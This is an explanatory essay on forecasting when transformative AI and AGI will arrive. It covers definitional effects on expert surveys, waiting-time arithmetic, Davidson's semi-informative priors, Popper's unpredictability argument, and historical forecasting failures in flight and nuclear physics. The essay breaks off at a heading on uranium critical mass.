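# Forecasting the timeline of transformative AI and of alignment from theory

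## What it means to forecast a technology from theory

Forecasting a technology from theory means estimating when it will arrive, and whether it will do its job, from an account of how it works. An engineer who knows how much thrust and fuel a rocket needs to reach orbit can tell, before anyone has flown one, which designs will fail and how far present engines fall short. With a guess about how fast engines improve, the engineer can also estimate roughly when they will be good enough. Many people now want a forecast of this kind for when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to remake the economy, and whether anyone will know by then how to make it do what people intend.

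### Transformative AI, AGI and alignment

Transformative AI is future AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that needed a name for the kind of AI it worried about. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Forecasters who want a measurable definition often use a tenfold acceleration of economic growth instead.

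Unlike transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities. It roughly means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, at least as well as they do it, though the details are unsettled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, lists eight definitions in use, from "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter to the automation of AI research itself. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the more inclusive idea. A system that sped up science enormously could qualify while lacking many ordinary human skills.

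Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. A system can be very capable and badly aligned, so transformative AI and alignment need separate forecasts.

A timeline, in this field, is a forecast of when something will arrive.

### How the definition moves the date

A survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 provides the clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for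 tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

The two forecasts are 69 years apart, though they should be nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the people asked about occupations had first estimated when four particular jobs would be automated, then tried to think of one that would be among the last. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give a later date.

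Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and others gave a probability for each of several fixed years. On the question about tasks, those who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

Other gaps arise because the forecasts are about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. That lag may not apply to AI, because software spreads faster than electric motors. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects little effect on jobs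 before 2045 do not necessarily disagree.

The forecasts of 2026 show how wide the spread can get:

- In February, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033. Their question turns on four checkable conditions, and Sarma and colleagues argue that checkable targets tend to be narrower than the general idea, which pulls the dates earlier.
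- In April and May, the expert panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050, on the assumption that AGI arrives this century at all. Its AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.
- The consultancy Forrester went by its own published definition and announced that AGI had already come, in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026).

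Definitions can't account for the whole spread in these forecasts, which come from different people in different months. But even the same people with the same evidence give different dates when the definition changes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They gave only a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

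### Theory, trend and judgement

A forecaster can predict when a technology will arrive from theory, from a trend or from expert judgement. Theory gives a causal explanation of what the technology requires and how much of it. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend without having to explain why it holds. Expert judgement is the estimate that knowledgeable people give when asked.

Trend extrapolation, theory and judgement fail in different ways. A trend can break without warning, and what it measures may be only loosely related to what people care about. A theory can give reason to expect a change in the trend before it appears in the data, but it can also be wrong about what the technology requires. Judgement can use evidence that nobody has modelled, but it is also affected by how the question is worded. One person's answers can also imply different forecasts depending on the method.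 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years to go, while direct questions had produced 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

Most serious forecasts combine theory with extrapolation, measurement and judgement. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, began their November forecast with several extrapolations. One extended the speed-up that AI developers' staff reported in their own work, and gave a date of mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Another extended the share of research tasks that the developer Anthropic had automated, and gave late 2027. They then used a causal model in which automation speeds up research. They discarded every run that did not match a new estimate, by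 the independent evaluator METR, of how much AI was already accelerating progress at Anthropic. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027. Finally, they made an overall judgement, and wrote that METR's estimate was the biggest single influence on it. The theory therefore provided the forecast's structure, but most of the change in the date came from a measurement.

Forecasters can also overrule theory with their own judgement, so anyone quoting a date from a forecasting group needs to know whether it is the model's output or a person's estimate. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland's personal median for the automation of coding was a year and a half later than the model's output. His median for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything was a year and a half earlier than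 the model's, because he thought the model left out some ways in which AI would speed up its own development.

### The steps of a forecast from theory

Take a battery-powered airliner, a simpler case than AI. A forecast from theory has to answer five questions about it.

1. **Is it possible?** Does anything in physics rule out a passenger aircraft that flies on batteries?
2. **How much of what does it require?** The weight of the aircraft and the length of the route fix how much energy each kilogram of battery must hold. This is the requirement: the amount of some measurable input that the technology needs in order to work.
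3. **How fast is the supply growing?** Here the forecaster needs the record of how quickly batteries have improved, and a reason to think the improvement will go on.
4. **Does progress feed back on itself?** Electric airliners do not invent better batteries. AI systems do help to build better AI systems, and that can make the growth rate itself grow.
5. **Will the result do what people want?** An aircraft that gets off the ground may still be unsafe to board. For AI this is the problem of alignment.

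Theory helps most with the first two questions. Even forecasts "from theory" nearly always rely on trends to answer the third. A good answer to one question also doesn't answer the next, since knowing that something is possible doesn't establish when it will happen.

### The waiting-time formula

The second and third steps combine into a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose the supply of the input multiplies by the same factor every year. After *t* years it equals the present supply times that factor to the power *t*. Set this equal to the requirement, solve for *t*, and the result is:

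**years to arrival = log(requirement / present supply) / log(yearly growth factor of supply)**

If a technology needs 1,000 times the present supply of something, and the supply doubles every year, the wait is log(1,000) / log(2), or about ten years, since ten doublings multiply the supply by 1,024. AI forecasters have applied this formula to computation.

The two numbers that go into the formula do not do equal damage when they are wrong.

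| Supply multiplies each year by | Wait if the requirement is 100 times present supply | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | Added by each further factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 years | 17.0 years | 22.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 2 | 6.6 years | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 6.6 years | 1.7 years |

If the supply doubles every year, getting the requirement wrong by a factor of ten shifts the forecast by 3.3 years, whether the technology was seven years away or seventy. An error in the growth rate changes the entire wait proportionally. If the supply doubles every two years instead, a wait of ten years becomes twenty and a wait of seventy becomes 140.

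This is why a crude theory can still be useful when supply grows fast. A forecaster who knows the requirement only to within a factor of 1,000 can then place the date within a ten-year window. A crude theory is much less useful when supply grows slowly, because at 10% a year, an error of just a factor of ten moves the date by 24 years. The formula also assumes a constant growth rate. Feedback would make the date earlier, and a shortage of money or materials would make it later.

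*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecast uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon such an AI would need from three years to one, and his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In a simple calculation with a constant doubling time, the lower requirement saves about nine months at the old pace, and the faster doubling shortens the remaining wait by more than a quarter. The forecast's actual model is more elaborate. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

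The formula gives an answer for any requirement, even one with no basis. Neither the three-year figure nor the one-year figure came from theory, and Kokotajlo made the revision after being impressed by a new model. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponded to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one did.

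### Medians, probabilities and calibration

Nobody knows the requirement or the growth rate exactly, so a forecast should be a probability distribution that gives the chance of arrival by 2030, by 2040 and so on, including some chance that the technology never arrives. People usually summarize the distribution by its median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* (2026) explains that the average doesn't work as a summary, because the average date is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that the technology never arrives.

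The mode, or single most likely year, is often earlier than the median, because delays can run on for decades while an early arrival can't come before the present. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was their most likely year, though their medians were later. When the group published new forecasts around the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the new dates with the old mode and reported a long delay. Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 was nearly four years after the 2027 mode, but his own median had moved by about two and a half years.

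A forecast's date can also depend on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median of 2050 applies only if that happens. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore half of 80%, or about 40%, and it passes 50% sometime in the late 2050s.

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts. If someone gives a technology a 50% chance of arriving by 2033 and it doesn't, they may still be well calibrated, because they should see that result about half the time.

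A missed date is evidence about a forecast, and its weight depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to arrival by that date. Suppose one person gave a 90% chance of arrival by 2030 and another gave 30%, and nothing arrives. The first had left 10% for that outcome and the second 70%, so the miss favours the second forecast by seven to one. Developments that come earlier than expected count the same way. In August 2026 even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate in November. They reasonably looked for a fault in the model, though an event that unlikely does not prove it wrong.

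AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build a track record of predicting when it will arrive. Metaculus forecasters are well calibrated on questions that have resolved, most of which were short-range and sharply defined. Sarma and colleagues caution that this calibration does not guarantee accuracy about an event without precedent.

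## What theory can settle in advance, and why discoveries are hard to date

Theory can show that a machine is possible long before anyone can build it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation that governs how fast a rocket can go:

**gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)**

Reaching low orbit takes a speed gain of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what is lost to gravity and air resistance. Gunpowder exhaust leaves a rocket at roughly 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh about 12,000 times as much on the launch pad as in orbit, and nobody can build such a rocket. Liquid hydrogen burning in liquid oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, which lowers the ratio to about 8.5. Tsiolkovsky proposed that combination in the same work, 23 years before the first liquid-fuelled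 rocket flew.

Sputnik reached orbit in 1957, but no one could have used the equation to predict that year rather than 1937 or 2007. The date depended on pumps, alloys and guidance systems, and on governments willing to pay for missiles.

The engineer Eric Drexler called this kind of work exploratory engineering, and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he applied it to factories that would assemble products molecule by molecule. An exploratory engineer may assume tools that don't exist yet, but not unknown physics. The design need only be simple enough to analyse, with margins so wide that it would still work if the estimates of friction or strength were badly off. If the analysis holds, it sets a lower bound on what future engineers will be able to do. It doesn't show when they will be able to do it, or how to get from today's tools to the ones it assumes.

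More than thirty years later, nobody has built Drexler's factories. Some scientists doubt that anyone could. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms, and Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers.

### Simon Newcomb and the flying machine

It is harder to prove that a machine is impossible than to prove that it is possible, because one design that works on paper is enough to show possibility, while an impossibility proof has to rule out every design, including the ones nobody has thought of.

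Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American astronomers of his day, came close to attempting this kind of forecast for aeroplanes. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he wrote that the answer depended first of all on whether people would make "the requisite scientific discoveries". He expected the first successful flyer to be the work of a watchmaker and to "carry nothing heavier than an insect" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009).

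Newcomb's main argument was geometric. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of an article he published in October 1903, explains that if an inventor enlarges a flying machine without changing its design, its weight grows as the cube of its length but its wing area grows only as the square. A machine with every dimension doubled weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the load. A model that flies therefore proves little about a machine big enough to carry a person. Newcomb also asked how an aeroplane, which stays up only while it moves forward, could stop without falling.

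The geometry is correct, and it still constrains aircraft designers. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine of twice the size can carry the extra load by flying about 40% faster. Designers can also change the shape, hollow out the structure and fit a lighter engine. A pilot can land while still moving and stop on the ground. Two months after Newcomb's article, the Wright brothers flew a machine that weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot.

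Newcomb had concluded that ingenuity with existing materials and forces would keep failing. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American pointed out that his machine used no new force or material. Newcomb's physics had ruled out some designs, and he had treated them as the only possible ones.

The engineer Octave Chanute made a better forecast. In *Chanute Experiments*, he wrote that flying machines still lacked a light enough motor and a way to stay stable in the air, and he expected rapid progress if inventors solved both problems. He gave no date, but anyone who followed work on engines and gliders could have used his forecast to judge how close flight was.

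### Could AGI be impossible?

Nobody has an equation for intelligence comparable to Tsiolkovsky's. The usual argument that AGI is possible starts from the fact that brains exist. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set it out in three steps before rejecting it:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Its behaviour over time follows physical laws.
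3. A universal computer can simulate any such system to whatever precision anyone wants. This is a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed, with a quantum computer as the machine.

It follows that nothing in principle stops a computer from doing what a brain does.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith object that the third step is a conjecture about physics, and that a simulation would need the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Both points are fair, but AI developers don't try to copy a brain particle by particle. A weaker version of the argument is enough: some arrangement of matter has human intelligence, and evolution produced it without any understanding. That makes it hard to believe that no other arrangement could work, but it doesn't establish that computer chips can do the job affordably, or how long engineers will need. Birds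 provided the same kind of evidence about flight, and Newcomb could still argue that nothing large enough to carry a man would fly.

Landgrebe and Smith add their own argument that no training data can adequately sample human behaviour. A system that learns from examples can be relied on only when new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. They hold that human behaviour doesn't meet this condition because it is non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one path through time can differ from the average over all possible paths. They illustrate non-ergodicity with a bet that multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, yet the typical gambler loses about 5% a round.

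People also learn from a limited past and have to act in a future that differs from it, so the argument needs a further reason why brains can cope with this and machines can't. The reason Landgrebe and Smith give is that the whole human organism is too complex for any mathematical model to capture. But the dispute is over whether a machine needs such a model to be intelligent.

They also try to explain away the high test scores of AI systems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorisation inflates scores, but some of the flawed tests had lowered them by rejecting correct answers. Memorisation also can't explain how AI systems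 reached gold-medal standard at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable, and the rebuttal

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that a computer could in principle think like a person. They claim to prove that nobody can feasibly get there by machine learning.

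They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program below some fixed size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, so long as her chance of success isn't negligible. The paper calls this problem AI-by-Learning. The proof that it is intractable has four steps:

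1. Take a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each with a yes-or-no label. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. An earlier proof had established that this is intractable: as the strings get longer, the work needed grows out of all proportion.
2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
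3. Feed her method the strings and labels from Perfect-vs-Chance, and test the program it produces on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
4. Her method would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts the first step. So she can't have such a method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that impressive systems are "decoys".

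The proof's third step is flawed because it runs Dr. Ingenia's method on labels from an arbitrary source, when the method only had to work on human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) shows that the same argument applies if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then establish that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, which computers have done since 2012, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

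Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess. An arbitrary source, by contrast, might scramble its labels with a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to learn. The theorem shows that some sources are too hard for any fast learner, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't establish whether human behaviour is one of them.

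Guerzhoy sees no easy way to repair the proof. A valid proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for the built-in assumptions of real learning methods, some of which may suit the task very well. Arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones, may not fix the proof, because people do long calculations with pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that AI-by-Learning is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

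Even a repaired theorem would be about imitating people, which transformative AI doesn't have to do. Newcomb's argument and the Ingenia proof fail in a similar way, since each applies a true result about some cases to a case that nobody has shown to be among them.

### The argument that nobody can date a discovery

If AGI is possible, its date may still be unknowable. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for this in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was the idea that history follows laws which let people foresee its course. Applied to a technology, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

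1. When the technology arrives depends on discoveries that people have not yet made.
2. Nobody can know now what people will only discover later.
3. So nobody can know now when the technology will arrive.

The second premise is nearly a logical truth, because anyone who knew today what next year's discovery would be would have made the discovery today. Popper thought this held for any predictor, including a calculating machine set to predict its own future results.

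The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the premise its best-known illustration in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre argues that nobody can predict a radically new concept without already having it.

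In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch turned this into a distinction between prediction and prophecy. A prediction, such as the date of the next eclipse, follows from a good explanation of how something works, while a prophecy is a claim about something nobody can know yet because it depends on knowledge people haven't yet created. Deutsch is confident that AGI is possible, since this follows from his principle about universal computers. He has also argued that AGI needs a breakthrough in understanding creativity, which would make any date for it a prophecy.

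The first premise is true of some technologies more than others. Popper accepted predictions that don't depend on new knowledge. A shipyard, for example, can predict when it will finish a ship. Rockets after Tsiolkovsky were in between, because the theory was complete but the engineering wasn't. For AI, the premise is the main point of dispute. The waiting-time formula applies if today's methods will produce transformative AI once developers apply enough computation, since little is then left to discover, but it doesn't apply if some essential idea is missing, as Deutsch believes.

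MacIntyre's example also depends on how the forecaster describes the invention. A Stone Age forecaster could have correctly predicted a way to move heavy loads without dragging them, without inventing anything. People forecast vaccines and flying machines by what they will do, and they can forecast AGI the same way, without knowing how to build it. But a description of what a machine does doesn't include a requirement that a forecaster can put into a formula.

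The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Nobody can know what a discovery will contain before somebody makes it, but some dates could still be more likely than others, and a forecaster could reasonably assign them higher probabilities.

### Putting a probability on an unknown discovery

The simplest way to do this uses only how long people have been trying. It comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

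Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance, *p*, of producing AGI. Before the research starts, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each failed year makes high values of *p* less plausible. After *n* failed years, the chance that the next year succeeds works out at 1/(*n* + 2), so the chance that it fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Multiply the chances of failure over the next *k* years and nearly everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). The chance of at least one success is what remains:

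**chance of success within *k* more years = *k* / (*n* + *k* + 1)**

This reaches 50% when *k* equals *n* + 1, so the median wait is about as long as people have already been waiting.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of AGI by the end of 2036.

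That answer depends heavily on choices that have little to do with AI. The 20% falls to 7% if the count starts in 1800, with the Industrial Revolution, and rises to 43% if it starts in 2000, around when computing power on the scale of a brain became affordable. The definition of an attempt matters even more. If each attempt is a year of one researcher's work, the chance rises to 71%, because the field is growing fast. That figure implies about two and a half times as many researcher-years between 2020 and 2036 as in all the years before.

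The deeper fault is the starting assumption that every value of *p* is equally likely, which gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success. Under that assumption, the people at the Dartmouth workshop should have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years, or 99% if each month counts as an attempt instead of each year.

Tom Davidson's remedy is to use other ambitious projects to set a more sensible chance of success for the first attempt, which makes the prior "semi-informative". One of his comparison groups was 11 major advances that a serious scientific field was openly trying to achieve, with a median completion time of 75 years. From this and three other groups, he settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. If the first-year chance is 1/*N*, the formula becomes *k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1), and Laplace's rule is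 the special case where *N* is 2.

The table gives each version's estimate, as of the end of 2020, of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

| Count failures from | Laplace's rule (first-year chance 1 in 2) | First-year chance 1 in 100 | First-year chance 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| 1956 | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| 2000 | 43% | 12% | 5% |

The start date hardly matters if the first-year chance is sensible, because a person who never expected quick success learns little from decades of failure. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, 64 failed years lower the chance for the following year only to 1 in 364.

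Forecasters must also choose how quickly failure should lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains this choice as a number of imaginary past successes. With one imaginary success, an estimate that starts at 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after 100 failures, but with ten it falls only to 1 in 110. Davidson used one for most of his work and found that plausible alternatives made little difference.

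The estimate still depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when each attempt was a calendar year, 8% when it was a 1% increase in the total research ever done, and 15% when it was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. The last two estimates were higher because research and computation were growing quickly, so an unusually large share of all attempts would fall in the coming years. Davidson then took a weighted average of these versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and reached 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition.

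A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense for AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of objection by saying that nobody has to take the trials literally. He treats them as a convenient way to generate a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take, and judges them by whether that distribution looks reasonable.

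Deutsch goes further, arguing that when an outcome depends on knowledge nobody has created, people don't know what the possible outcomes are and so can't assign them probabilities. This would be a strong objection to probabilities meant as facts about the world, like the odds at roulette. But Davidson's are degrees of belief, which people can't avoid having. A government that decides not to prepare for AGI by 2036, for example, is acting as if the chance were low. Deutsch is right, though, that Davidson's number has little support, since it rests on a handful of comparison cases and one person's view of which are relevant.

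The calculation also leaves out most of the evidence, because it takes no account of what AI systems can do, only of the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. Davidson noted in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. By December 2026 the same omission makes them too low. Adding six more years without AGI to the calendar-year version lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to under 3%, even though AI improved enormously in those years. The Metaculus forecasters who gave 50% by 2033 were using the evidence that this method ignores. Semi-informative priors are best seen as a starting point, before considering any evidence about AI systems themselves.

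### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close. The title refers to a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm gets people out of a building because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no event before AGI to have that effect, because people could always argue about what the signs meant.

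Yudkowsky argued against predicting when AGI will arrive, because he thought confident forecasts of timing were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. He reasoned that a technology arrives when the best-informed people work out how to build it, so what an average expert knows is poor evidence about when that will happen. Experts also judge difficulty by their present tools, which will soon improve, and not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two.

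He also doubted that experts who called AGI distant were basing the claim on any model. At a conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on a particular test of language understanding. Within months, the best score had risen to around 70%. His complaint is weaker now that groups such as the AI Futures Project publish their models and revise them every few months.

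Yudkowsky made the point again with Nate Soares in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book about the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that it can be easy to predict that a technology is coming but hard to predict when. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, the first person to foresee a nuclear chain reaction. When he warned the US government about atomic weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. They stress that someone who doesn't know when AI will arrive doesn't know that it is far off either.

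Szilard's case shows that someone can understand a possibility without knowing when it will happen. But he must have put some real probability on the next several years, since he thought the matter urgent enough for a letter.

### Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright

Much of the support for the view that experts can't see a technology coming comes from a few stories about flight and nuclear energy. Yudkowsky used them, as did the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). In *Failures in technology forecasting*, Aird (2020) agreed with much of what they concluded but found the stories to be weaker evidence than they seem.

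In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning, in the usual telling, Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Ord notes in a footnote that the two events were not independent, because Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard and set him looking for a way round it. Historians disagree about exactly when Szilard had the idea and how complete it was, and Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. A commenter replied to Aird that a forecast which provokes its own refutation makes technology look even less predictable, and that seems right. But Szilard didn't know of any element that would sustain a chain reaction. Identifying one took the discovery of nuclear fission in uranium at the end of 1938, so nobody in 1933 could have worked out a date from what Rutherford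 or Szilard knew.

In 1939, Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When someone asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means "that we may die of it". Less than four years later, Fermi was running the first nuclear reactor.

This one result favours a forecast of 50% over Fermi's 10% by five to one, but it can't show that he was badly calibrated. He was also estimating whether a chain reaction would work at all, not when it would be achieved. The clearest failure was in communication, since most people take "remote possibility" to mean well below 10%.

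Wilbur Wright's remark is the most quoted and has the worst evidence behind it. In a 1908 speech to a French flying club, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years". They flew in 1903. Aird points out that Wright was telling the story after the flight, when it made the achievement sound more impressive. Wright may have improved the story, misremembered it, or said something in a bad mood that he never meant as a forecast. *If Anyone Builds It* gives his prediction as a thousand years, which is twenty times longer, so the remark shouldn't count for much as data.

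Suppose he did mean it, and expected an average wait of 50 years. If he also thought that flight, until it happened, was equally likely to come in any given year, then his hazard rate, the chance of it happening in the next year if it hadn't happened yet, was 2%. At that rate, the chance of flight within two years is about 4%. A forecaster with a constant hazard rate will give the same expected wait right up to the day the thing happens, just as someone rolling a 20-sided die should always expect 20 more rolls before a 1. Being wrong in this way is sometimes unavoidable, but ruling out an early success would have been a mistake.

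Newcomb's case supports Yudkowsky and Ord better than Wright's does, because Newcomb published his reasons before the event. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that the *New York Times* also published its reasoning in October 1903, when it suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years. The newspaper based this forecast on a theory that compared engineers to the natural selection that had given birds their wings, which had nothing to do with how engineers work.

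The last case is the atomic bomb as a whole. Governments kept the work secret, and Yudkowsky observed that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Harry Truman didn't hear about the American programme until he became president, and most of the people working on it didn't know its purpose. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had programmes. The public's surprise is therefore evidence of secrecy, but is only weak evidence about whether a well-informed person could have predicted the bomb.

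Even if all four stories were accurate, they couldn't show how often experts are wrong, because people chose them for being failures. Suppose experts have confidently dismissed 1,000 technologies. If they were wrong 1% of the time, there are ten blunders to find, and if they were wrong 99% of the time, there are 990. Someone looking for four would find them either way, so Aird thinks the stories barely help distinguish the two error rates.

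Chosen examples can still show that a leading scientist's confident dismissal doesn't settle the matter. That may be enough for Ord's purpose, which was to warn people against betting their lives on such dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo added in a reply to Aird that chosen examples can also set a minimum for how often such surprises happen, if the examples come from a small group. If there have been only about 100 technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and both of those took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of such technologies did.

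The stories are also poor tests of forecasting from theory, because the people in them lacked a reliable figure for what the technology required. Wright was pessimistic in 1901 after a season in which his gliders produced far less lift than he had expected from the published tables. That winter the brothers built a wind tunnel and made better tables. In 1939, Fermi didn't know how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases. Once physicists in wartime Britain had an estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need, they were willing to predict when one could be ready.

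## Forecasts from a known requirement: the atomic bomb, fusion and quantum computers

An atomic bomb needs a certain mass of uranium, a fusion reactor needs fuel that stays hot and dense for long enough, and a code-breaking quantum computer needs a certain number of qubits, the quantum version of a computer's bits. Physicists worked out all three requirements, at least roughly, before anyone could meet them, so these technologies should be among the easiest to forecast from theory. The best forecasts of the first atomic bomb were very accurate, but most forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were years too late, and the forecasts for fusion were decades too early.

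### The critical mass of uranium

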